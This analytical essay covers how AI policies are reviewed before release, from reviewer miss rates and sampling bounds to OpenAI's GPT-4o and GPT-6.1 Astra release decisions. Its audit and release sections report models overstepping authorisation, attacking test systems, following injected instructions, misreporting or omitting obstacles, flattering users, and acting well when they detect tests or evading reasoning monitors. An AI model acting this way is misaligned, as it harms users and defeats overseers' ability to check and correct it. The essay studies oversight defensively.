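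To see what such a difference is worth, suppose an AI reviewer misses half of all bad policies, and a second reviewer who also misses half can reject what the first approves. If $m$ is the share each misses and $\phi$ the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \phi\,m(1-m).$$

With $m = 0.5$, this is 25% for independent reviewers, about 35% at a correlation of 0.41 and 40% at 0.60. In this example, a human is a more useful second reviewer than another AI model, although neither is close to independent.

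Rejecting whatever either reviewer dislikes also rejects more good policies. Working out which reviewer to believe in each case has proved difficult. Someone who always knew whether to trust the committee or Sonnet would have been right 78.0% of the time, but the methods that Shi and colleagues tried did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), combining human and AI judgments gained only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. People were right and the AI model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions in that study.

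Human review worked better in fact-checking. Jain and colleagues had people judge only the sentences their AI rater was unsure about, which raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI rater alone to 89.3%. None of these participants specialized in reviewing AI systems, so experts might help more.

Another reply to the objection is that reviewers can use evidence that played no part in training. They can run the agent's programs on new tests, compare its predictions with what happened, or examine the model's internal activity. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues, however, that people are unlikely to take expensive action because of internal evidence unless they also see the model misbehave. Internal evidence may be most useful for showing reviewers where to look for bad behaviour. They shouldn't push the model too hard, because enough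 pressure might make any model look bad.

Finally, reviewers may have an easier task than people comparing behaviours in training, because they judge whether a policy is safe to release rather than which of two behaviours is better. Someone who can't tell which of two plans for running a power grid is better may still see that one of them disables the emergency shut-off. However, the task is easier only when the policy has a visible fault. To approve a policy, reviewers must rule out hidden faults, which is often what people could not do in training.

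So the objection holds for a review that repeats the training ratings with the same people, time limits and information. A better-designed review can catch some of what the raters missed, but none of the replies is a reason to expect it to catch everything.

### What an imperfect review is worth

A review can miss many bad policies and still be worthwhile. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a policy is bad, and releasing a bad policy does 100 units of harm. Reviewers wrongly reject 10% of good policies, each wrong rejection loses 10 units, and the review itself costs 1. If the reviewers miss a share $m$ of bad policies, the expected costs are

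$$\text{no review: } 0.1 \times 100 = 10, \qquad \text{review: } 0.1 \times m \times 100 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 10 + 1 = 10m + 1.9.$$

The review pays if $10m + 1.9 < 10$, which means that it has to miss fewer than 81% of bad policies.

This requirement is easy to meet partly because releasing an unreviewed policy is such a bad option here. The developer could also release nothing and lose 10 units whenever the policy was good. That gives an expected loss of 9 units, which is lower than the expected loss from releasing the policy unreviewed. Review is better than releasing nothing only if it misses fewer than 71% of bad policies.

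The table shows how changing one number in the example affects these limits. A review is the best of the three options only if its miss rate is below both limits.

| Change to the example | Limit compared with releasing unreviewed | Limit compared with releasing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 71% |
| A bad policy does 1,000 units of harm | 98% | 7% |
| A bad policy does 10 units of harm | Review never pays | Review always pays |
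| Only 5% of policies are bad | 61% | Review always pays |
| Reviewers wrongly reject 40% of good policies | 54% | 44% |

When a policy could do very large harm, almost any review is better than releasing it unreviewed, but a review must be very good to be better than not releasing the policy at all. A developer who compares the review only with an unreviewed release will therefore be too quick to conclude that its reviewers are good enough. When the possible harm is small, the developer should release the policy without review. Harm that people can undo is effectively smaller, so a review is worth most when the harm would be irreversible.

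The same reasoning applies when reviewers can't tell whether a policy is good. Suppose they judge 60% of policies perfectly and can't judge the other 40%, which are no better or worse than the rest. Rejecting all the policies they can't judge loses an expected 3.6 units of benefit, while approving them all does an expected 4 units of harm, so the choice hardly matters. If a bad policy does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm from approving them rises to 40 units, and reviewers should reject whatever they can't judge.

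### Why the review has to be independent

These calculations treat the miss rate as fixed, but it can rise if developers train on the reviewers' verdicts. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) gives an example in which 90% of a team's ideas for training an AI produce a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its designers don't want. The team has a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail.

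If the team saves the test for the end and throws away every system that fails, a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. This follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = 1.$$

If the team instead penalises the system during training for failing the test, MacDermott thinks the chance of an aligned system probably stays at 10%. The example assumes that a small change to any misaligned system would let it pass, so training would most likely make that change and leave the system misaligned. Similarly, stopping strangers and asking them to translate a sentence into French will mostly pick out French speakers, but advertising a large prize for the translation will mostly attract people who looked it up.

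Repeated submissions can defeat a review even when nobody trains on its verdicts. Suppose a team can produce only bad policies, each with an independent 30% chance of passing. If it may submit up to five, the chance that one passes is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%.$$

In MacDermott's example, retrying is reasonable because one system in ten is aligned and an aligned system usually passes the test. Here there is no good policy to find, so each new submission only gives the reviewers another chance to approve a bad one.

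A team usually doesn't know which of these situations it is in, but its failures are evidence about that. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that the same people produce all the candidates from the same understanding, so each failure should lower their confidence in the rest. Suppose there are even odds that 20% of the team's ideas work or that none do. With MacDermott's test, a system that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned, while one that passes on the sixth, after five failures, has a 34% chance. Reviewers should therefore know how many earlier versions failed.

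Developers also learn from a rejection, especially if the reviewers explain it. If a team uses the reviewers' comments to hide each policy's faults a little better, five successive bad policies might have a 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes would then be about 97%. The developers would be treating the review as another reward and maximising it by hand. Refusing to give reasons would slow this down, but it would also keep honest developers from fixing real faults. Reviewers can reduce the problem by giving reasons and then checking the revised policy with different tests.

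MacDermott accepts that real validation is never as clean as in the example, because developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next. In practice, this causes far fewer problems than training directly on the test.

According to the reply to MacDermott, training on a test is sometimes even the better choice. If it raises the share of aligned systems from 10% to 60% but makes the test useless afterwards, the team has a 60% chance of an aligned system, compared with 50% if it had kept the test for the end. Keeping tests back is also expensive. In MacDermott's example, a team needs between five and six attempts on average before a system passes, and few companies would discard several training runs that cost 10 billion dollars each.

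This is a fair objection to holding back every test, but a developer with several tests can train on some and keep others for the review. A developer that trains on all of them has no good way to find out whether the training worked.

### Delay and false assurance

One could accept all this and still think that human review mostly adds delay or false assurance. Delay does harm when the policy is good. In the original example, if reviewers miss half of all bad policies, review is worth 3.1 units more than releasing the policy unreviewed. If waiting for the verdict loses more than about 3.4 units for each good policy, review is no longer worthwhile. Waiting can also be dangerous, for example if the new policy would replace an older one with a known safety fault.

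False assurance is the more serious worry. With the same reviewers, the chance that a policy is bad falls from 10% before the review to about 6% after it passes. If people assume that a policy that passed review is safe, they may use it more widely or relax other precautions. In this example, the review does more harm than good if that extra trust raises the harm from a bad policy by more than 62%.

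*Calibrating alignment evals* argues that test results mean little unless people know how many faults the tests miss. Suppose a policy passes 97% of its tests and the tests raise no false alarms. If the tests detect 99% of bad behaviour, about 3% of the policy's behaviour in testing was bad. If they detect 60%, the figure is 5%, and if they detect only 10%, it is 30%.

AI assistance can make false assurance more likely. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help: one showed raters three possible answers, and the other split each question into smaller ones, most of which the AI model had already answered. Of the cases Sonnet got wrong, human committees got 36.7% right without help and 20.6% right with the first kind. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, so a developer who looked only at that would not have noticed the difference. On one set of unsafe plans, committees missed 10.3%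 without help, 18.8% with the first kind and 15.1% with the second. The study compared groups and did not establish that the help caused these differences.

Jain and colleagues found a way to help raters that largely avoided this. For sentences where their AI rater had low confidence, they showed people the search results and quotations it had found but withheld its reasoning and verdict. This made people more accurate when the AI rater was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. The benefit disappeared once raters had more practice, and by then those who saw the AI rater's full reasoning, verdict and confidence were less accurate than those who worked without the AI rater.

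## How final policies are reviewed and how well reviewers do

The most direct way to review a final policy is to run it many times and examine what it did. The reviewer watches videos of a robot, or reads logs of a language-model agent's messages, commands and results, often with the reasoning it wrote along the way. If she finds nothing wrong, she can conclude that failures are rare in situations like the ones she sampled. How low a failure rate she can infer depends on how many runs she reviewed and what share of failures she would have noticed.

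### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of trajectories, and the $n$ trajectories in the sample are independent. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If reviewers find no failures in 300 trajectories, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. An agent that does a million jobs a day could fail 10,000 times a day and still have a one-in-twenty chance of producing a sample with no failures.

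The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every failure. If she notices only a share $d$ of them, the bound becomes $3/(nd)$. With $d$ at 35%, 300 clean trajectories bound the failure rate at about 2.9%, and she would need about 857 to get back to 1%. If the evaluation gap is so wide that nobody can recognise the failure, $d$ is zero and no number of clean trajectories gives a bound.

Reviewers rarely know their $d$. One way to estimate it is to plant known errors among the trajectories and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 7 out of 20, the estimate is 35%, but a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 59% would fit that result. If the true rate is 15%, the bound on the failure rate is 6.7%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the ones left after training, because training has already favoured flaws that raters overlook.

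The trajectories also have to be independent. If the 300 come from 30 tasks with ten runs each, and the policy always does the same thing on the same task, they count as only 30 and the bound is 10%. The bound applies only to the mix of situations in the sample, so a thousand dry-weather deliveries without a failure are very little evidence of how the policy will perform on ice.

People cannot feasibly check for very rare failures by reading logs. To bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000, reviewers need 30,000 failure-free trajectories, even if they never miss a failure. At ten minutes each, that takes 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work for one person. If reviewers find a failure and the developers retrain the policy, the earlier trajectories come from a different policy, so strictly speaking the reviewers have to start again.

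### Showing people the moments that matter

Most of a long trajectory is routine, so researchers looked for ways to show people only the parts where something was at stake. Dan Amir and Ofra Amir's *HIGHLIGHTS* (2018) is a well-known early method. It scores each situation by how much the choice of action matters there:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the agent's own estimate of its return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Suppose an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man is next to a ghost, where its best move is worth 500 points and its worst is worth −300. The importance of that situation is 800. In an empty corridor, where every move is worth between 480 and 500, the importance is 20. The reviewer sees short clips around the most important situations, and a later step removes clips that look too much alike. In the study, people who watched these summaries identified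 the better of two agents more accurately than people who watched ordinary clips.

This works well for comparing skill, but it has a serious weakness as a safety review. The agent's own estimates determine which moments people see, so the summary leaves out consequences that the learned reward left out. For example, if a cleaning robot was never penalised for breaking things, its estimate is the same whether it drives around a vase or through it. The importance of that moment is then close to zero, and the summary omits it.

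Developers now mostly use language models to choose which logs people review. A model reads every log and flags the suspicious ones. It can notice that the agent broke a vase, even if the agent's reward ignored the damage. But if the model has a blind spot for some kind of problem, people don't see the logs it misses.

### A driving test for preferences

A policy could behave well in every sampled trajectory and still have learned the wrong trade-offs. Daniel Brown, Jordan Schneider and colleagues (2021) asked in *Value Alignment Verification* whether a person could check for this with a few well-chosen questions, much as a driving test assesses a driver without covering every road.

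Take a delivery robot that cares about minutes and breakages, and say that $w$ is the number of extra minutes it would spend to prevent one breakage. It has three plans:

| Plan | Minutes | Breakages |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 |
| Medium | 13 | 1 |
| Slow | 21 | 0 |

The medium plan is better than the fast one if $w$ is above 3, and better than the slow one if $w$ is below 8. A person whose $w$ is 5 therefore prefers the medium plan to both. If the robot answers these two comparisons the same way she does, its $w$ is also between 3 and 8, and it will choose the plan she wants. The two questions are enough to check its choice without running any deliveries.

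But they settle it only for these plans. If spending six extra minutes on another job would prevent a breakage, a robot with a $w$ of 7 will spend them, even though she would not. The questions have to cover the trade-offs the robot will meet. They also have to cover everything that matters, since a robot that passes this test may still terrify pedestrians.

The guarantee requires a rational agent whose answers reveal the reward it acts on. That may be reasonable for a robot whose designers can read its reward function. A language model can describe preferences it does not act on, and it may simply have learned which answers examiners like. The examiner must also be able to tell which plan is better. Auditors today still use short, pointed tests, but they put the agent in a situation and watch what it does, so they no longer have the proof.

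### Behavioural audits

A *system card* is the report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing how the model was tested and what the tests found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model stays within limits on what it may do. The card compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
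| A second model has refused to allow a command | Retrying something similar or getting round the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| The agent meets an access error or a policy warning at work | Looking for another way to do the forbidden thing | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking exercise has an easier prize hidden in the test system itself | Attacking the test system | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board urges the agent to leak data or approve illicit access | Following those instructions | 52% | 0% |
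| Office tasks with ambiguous instructions, under a rule about when to ask the user | Any unintended harmful outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI built some of these tests after Astra had finished training, so the model could not have been trained on them. The hacking exercise imitates an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI penalised cheating on other tasks during training, and the zeros are good evidence that the effect carried over to this exercise.

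OpenAI also ran Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and a judge looked for misconduct in the model's written reasoning. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for more serious misbehaviour, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave an automated process broader permissions than the task needed.

People can't read 54,000 logs, so in an audit like this they mostly see rates and some examples. The sample is large enough that if a perfect judge found no failures, the result would put an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 on the failure rate. But the same card reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating. A judge that reads this reasoning could therefore catch a smaller share of failures. If that share halved, flags would fall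 by half even if behaviour had not improved. This probably doesn't fully explain the drop in flags, because the hacking exercise measures what the model did and also shows a large improvement.

Test results would also be misleading if a model behaved well only when it suspected a test. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. Then only about 60 of 300 clean tests show how it would behave in real use, and the upper bound on how often it misbehaves there is 5% instead of 1%. If it recognises every test, the results give no bound. Reviewers could look for signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected a test, but this works only if the model writes its suspicion down.

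OpenAI accepts much of this. Six days after publishing the card, it added a warning that finding no failures in these tests does not establish reliability elsewhere.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute soon found Astra more likely than Sol and an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. (In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on.) Astra is a far better hacker than Sol, so Sol may have tried less often partly because it was less able to. Still, a reader of OpenAI's results alone would have expected Astra to attack less. Both sets of results can be right, because each covers only the situations its testers thought of.

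### How much a person adds

People who review policies today usually see an AI system's opinion as well. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI system alone, whichever was better.

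When people were better at the task than the AI system, the two together outperformed either one alone, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI system was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54 standard deviations. Combining people with AI systems gave more promising results on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Losses were typical on tasks that involved deciding between options, and reviewing a policy for release is a task of this kind.

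The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they used much weaker AI systems than today's. As AI systems improve, a human partner makes the result worse on more tasks. However, most of the experiments gave a person advice from an AI system and let her decide, and very few divided the task between them in advance. The findings are therefore a good reason not to let a reviewer overrule a better judge on a hunch, but a weak reason to exclude a reviewer who can do something the AI system can't.

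People have to know when advice is wrong to gain from it, and two well-known biases make this harder. *Automation bias* leads people to accept a system's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *Anchoring* pulls people's own judgement towards the suggestion when they see it first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced programmers supervising coding agents treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. These shortcuts usually work and save a lot of time.

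### When errors become rare

People also get worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for a target in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

A reviewer whose accuracy was measured on a faulty policy will therefore be less accurate at finding faults in a better one, so a clean sample from the better policy is weaker evidence than it seems. This doesn't mean that a safer policy leads to more accidents, because fewer targets are missed in total when targets are rarer. In 10,000 pictures, volunteers would miss about 350 targets at the higher rate and about 30 at the lower one.

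Keeping a person looking for an AI system's mistakes also becomes more expensive as the system becomes more reliable, an incentive problem that Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon have analysed as a question of contracts. Suppose that checking a log carefully takes effort worth 5 dollars to the reviewer, and that her employer can reward her only for errors she finds. To make careful checking worthwhile, the bonus for finding an error has to be 50 dollars if one log in ten contains an error, and 5,000 dollars if one in a thousand does. Paying her by the hour avoids the large bonus but doesn't reward her for checking carefully.

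Planting errors also helps here. If the employer plants an error in one log in fifty and pays the reviewer for finding those too, a bonus of about $250 is sufficient, and errors are common enough that she keeps expecting them.

### How overseeing wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues claim more broadly that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities oversight depends on. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine does more by itself, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared for the rare moments when she has to step in.

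Reviewers do worse when an agent repeatedly asks for approval. The user has her own work to finish, and to judge each request she has to know what the agent has done so far, what it plans and what could go wrong. After enough harmless requests, she stops reading them. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. Over time, people who leave a task to AI systems also get less practice at it, and newcomers may never learn it well enough to spot a mistake.

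User fatigue can also distort training. If a developer counts approvals as a sign of success, a tired user's quick click rewards the agent for whatever it showed her. The agent may then learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tire her less but give her less information. Wen and colleagues found the same mechanism with hurried raters, but here the agent's own behaviour helps cause the hurry.

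The evidence in this position paper is uneven. The research on automation bias and on operators who lose track of what the machine is doing is decades old and solid. The evidence on lasting damage from AI agents is much newer, and some of it is users' own accounts of how their attention drifts. Critics could reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives its user something to read, whereas an agent asks her to authorise an action while it is still working. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how large the lasting effects are.

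Most of their argument concerns people who supervise an agent while it works. Someone who reviews a policy before release isn't holding up an agent, and her employer can give her as much time as it likes. But she still reads hundreds of similar logs, nearly all of them harmless, so fatigue and the rarity of errors affect her in the same way.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Mitchell and colleagues sort their remedies into six groups.

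| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction at the right moments | The reviewer writes down her own verdict before she sees the AI system's, or answers "what would change your mind?" before approving |
| Choosing which decisions need a person | Software checks whatever needs no judgement, and the agent presents related changes together rather than one at a time |
| Monitoring the reviewing | Planted errors, or a warning when review times fall while the approval rate stays the same |
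| Training | Regular practice at the underlying task without AI help |
| Workload | Enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long jobs |
| Roles | Reviewers know the field, gain nothing from an approval, and have no quota to fill |

Breaks, rotation and planted errors are practical because they don't rely on reviewers noticing their own tiredness. Writing down a verdict first takes little effort and directly addresses anchoring. It also leaves a record that a developer can use later to check whether its reviewers or its AI judges were right more often.

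Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring has drawbacks. It is a kind of workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the data to rank staff. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also leave a log open while they do something else, and people may dislike the friction. The package is a reasonable proposal, but the paper reports no experiment on whether the six groups together improve reviews, and the case for each part rests on older research in other settings.

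None of this helps if there is simply too much to review. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, puts the condition as

$$V \times L \le C,$$

where $V$ is the number of items that need review, $L$ is the time each one needs and $C$ is the reviewing time available. Suppose the workload $V \times L$ grows by a fixed percentage every year. Then extra capacity only postpones the moment when it exceeds $C$. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers buys 2.6 years. If the workload doubles every year, it buys one.

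Review continues past the limit but gets shallower. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where promotion leaves examiners less time for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

Naito proposes limiting how much material people can submit for review. He is thinking of open systems like patent offices and scientific journals, where anyone can submit, and his capacity limit is a hypothesis that he has not fitted to data. A developer is in a better position because it decides how many policies to put forward and how fast. AI assistance could also make review capacity grow by a percentage each year. The workload would then exceed capacity only if it grew by a larger percentage, but this assumes that the assistance is reliable.

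### Dividing the work

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues distinguish two ways to combine people and AI systems in oversight. In *rater assistance*, an AI system helps a person judge, for example by pointing out flaws. In *hybridization*, people and AI systems judge separately, and a rule determines whose verdict counts in each case. The same group's fact-checking experiment used hybridization, with people taking over only the cases where the AI rater was unsure.

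The findings of Vaccaro and colleagues support hybridization where the AI system is the better judge, because nobody then has to resist a persuasive opinion from the system. But it is difficult to choose a rule for which cases go to a person. Confidence is a poor guide if the AI system is confidently wrong, and a person will never see a failure that the system classifies as normal.

A partial remedy is to have people read some of the logs the AI system did not flag. Suppose it reads 54,000 logs and flags 540. People read all 540, plus 300 chosen at random from the other 53,460. If the 300 are clean and people would have noticed any failure, at most about 1% of the unflagged logs are failures. That could still be 535 failures, which is close to the number of logs flagged. To lower the limit to about 53, people would have to read 3,000 random unflagged logs and find them all clean. The random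 sample is still worth reading because the flagged logs alone give no information about what the AI system missed.

Deciding what counts as a failure is a separate task, and one that people are better placed to do. Bridgers and colleagues describe how a group might write the principles that an AI system should follow. Selected people first discuss a series of questions. The AI system turns their answers into draft principles and works out what these would mean in various situations. The people then criticise the draft, the AI system points out where their criticisms contradict what they said earlier, and the people decide whether they want the result. Before anyone reads the logs, a group could use the same process to decide what a release review should look for.

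### Two release decisions

Two OpenAI release decisions show how much it matters what a developer does with reviewers' doubts. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. In September 2026, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

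OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the first case in detail. The company ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, had experienced staff chat with the model, checked for dangerous misuse, and gave the update to a small number of users. The automated results were generally good and the users liked the update, but some of the experienced staff said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

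Nobody had told the testers to look for flattery, and no test in the release process measured it. The safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Tests for deception and made-up facts served mainly to track progress. So the only evidence against the update was the testers' impression, and OpenAI launched it based on the users' approval.

The users' approval in the trial was weak evidence, because OpenAI had also trained the model on user approval. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The testers were a more independent check, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, considered this the biggest mistake in the affair.

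The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. It later promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good.

Public information about the second case comes mainly from press comments by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. Mint adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and relied on outside tools when this was unsafe. The model was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks,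 and OpenAI found it hard to get that persistence without the model overstepping.

| | GPT-4o update, 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Automated tests, expert testers and a small group of users | OpenAI's safety staff, with internal tests |
| Evidence for release | Good test results and users' approval | Better writing and better work on long tasks |
| Evidence against | Some testers' sense that something was off | More misreporting than its predecessor, and actions beyond its authorisation |
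| Power to stop | Testers could advise, but their doubts did not block the launch | Falling short of the safety and alignment standard was enough |
| Outcome | Released, then withdrawn after about three days | Never released |

A model's tendency to deceive helped stop the release of a flagship product in 2026, whereas in 2025 it would have been something to track. OpenAI's promise after the first case may explain the change, but so may the circumstances. The company was under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just endorsed a call to slow down development. A single decision doesn't show whether the review would have been as strict at another time.

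Inaccurate reporting was also easier to measure than flattery. A test can compare an agent's report with the log of what it did and count the discrepancies, while OpenAI had no comparable count for flattery in April 2025. Jain's statements give no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, however, so outsiders can't judge how far it fell short or whether cancelling it was right. Users discovered within days that the GPT-4o update was a mistake, but no one outside the company used GPT-6.1 Astra, so a mistaken cancellation would probably go unnoticed.

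OpenAI planned to investigate the causes of the faults and use the model's base for further reinforcement learning, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). If that training penalises the same faults with the same tests, passing them afterwards will be weaker evidence of safety than passing them in September would have been.

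A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to its system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

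He argues that if a model is better at recognising tests but its scores are the same, OpenAI is losing ground. The omissions also resemble one of the two faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI disclosed the omissions and still released the model that made them, so it must have thought them mild enough to accept. Without the results for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell whether the released model was better or OpenAI had changed its standard for release.
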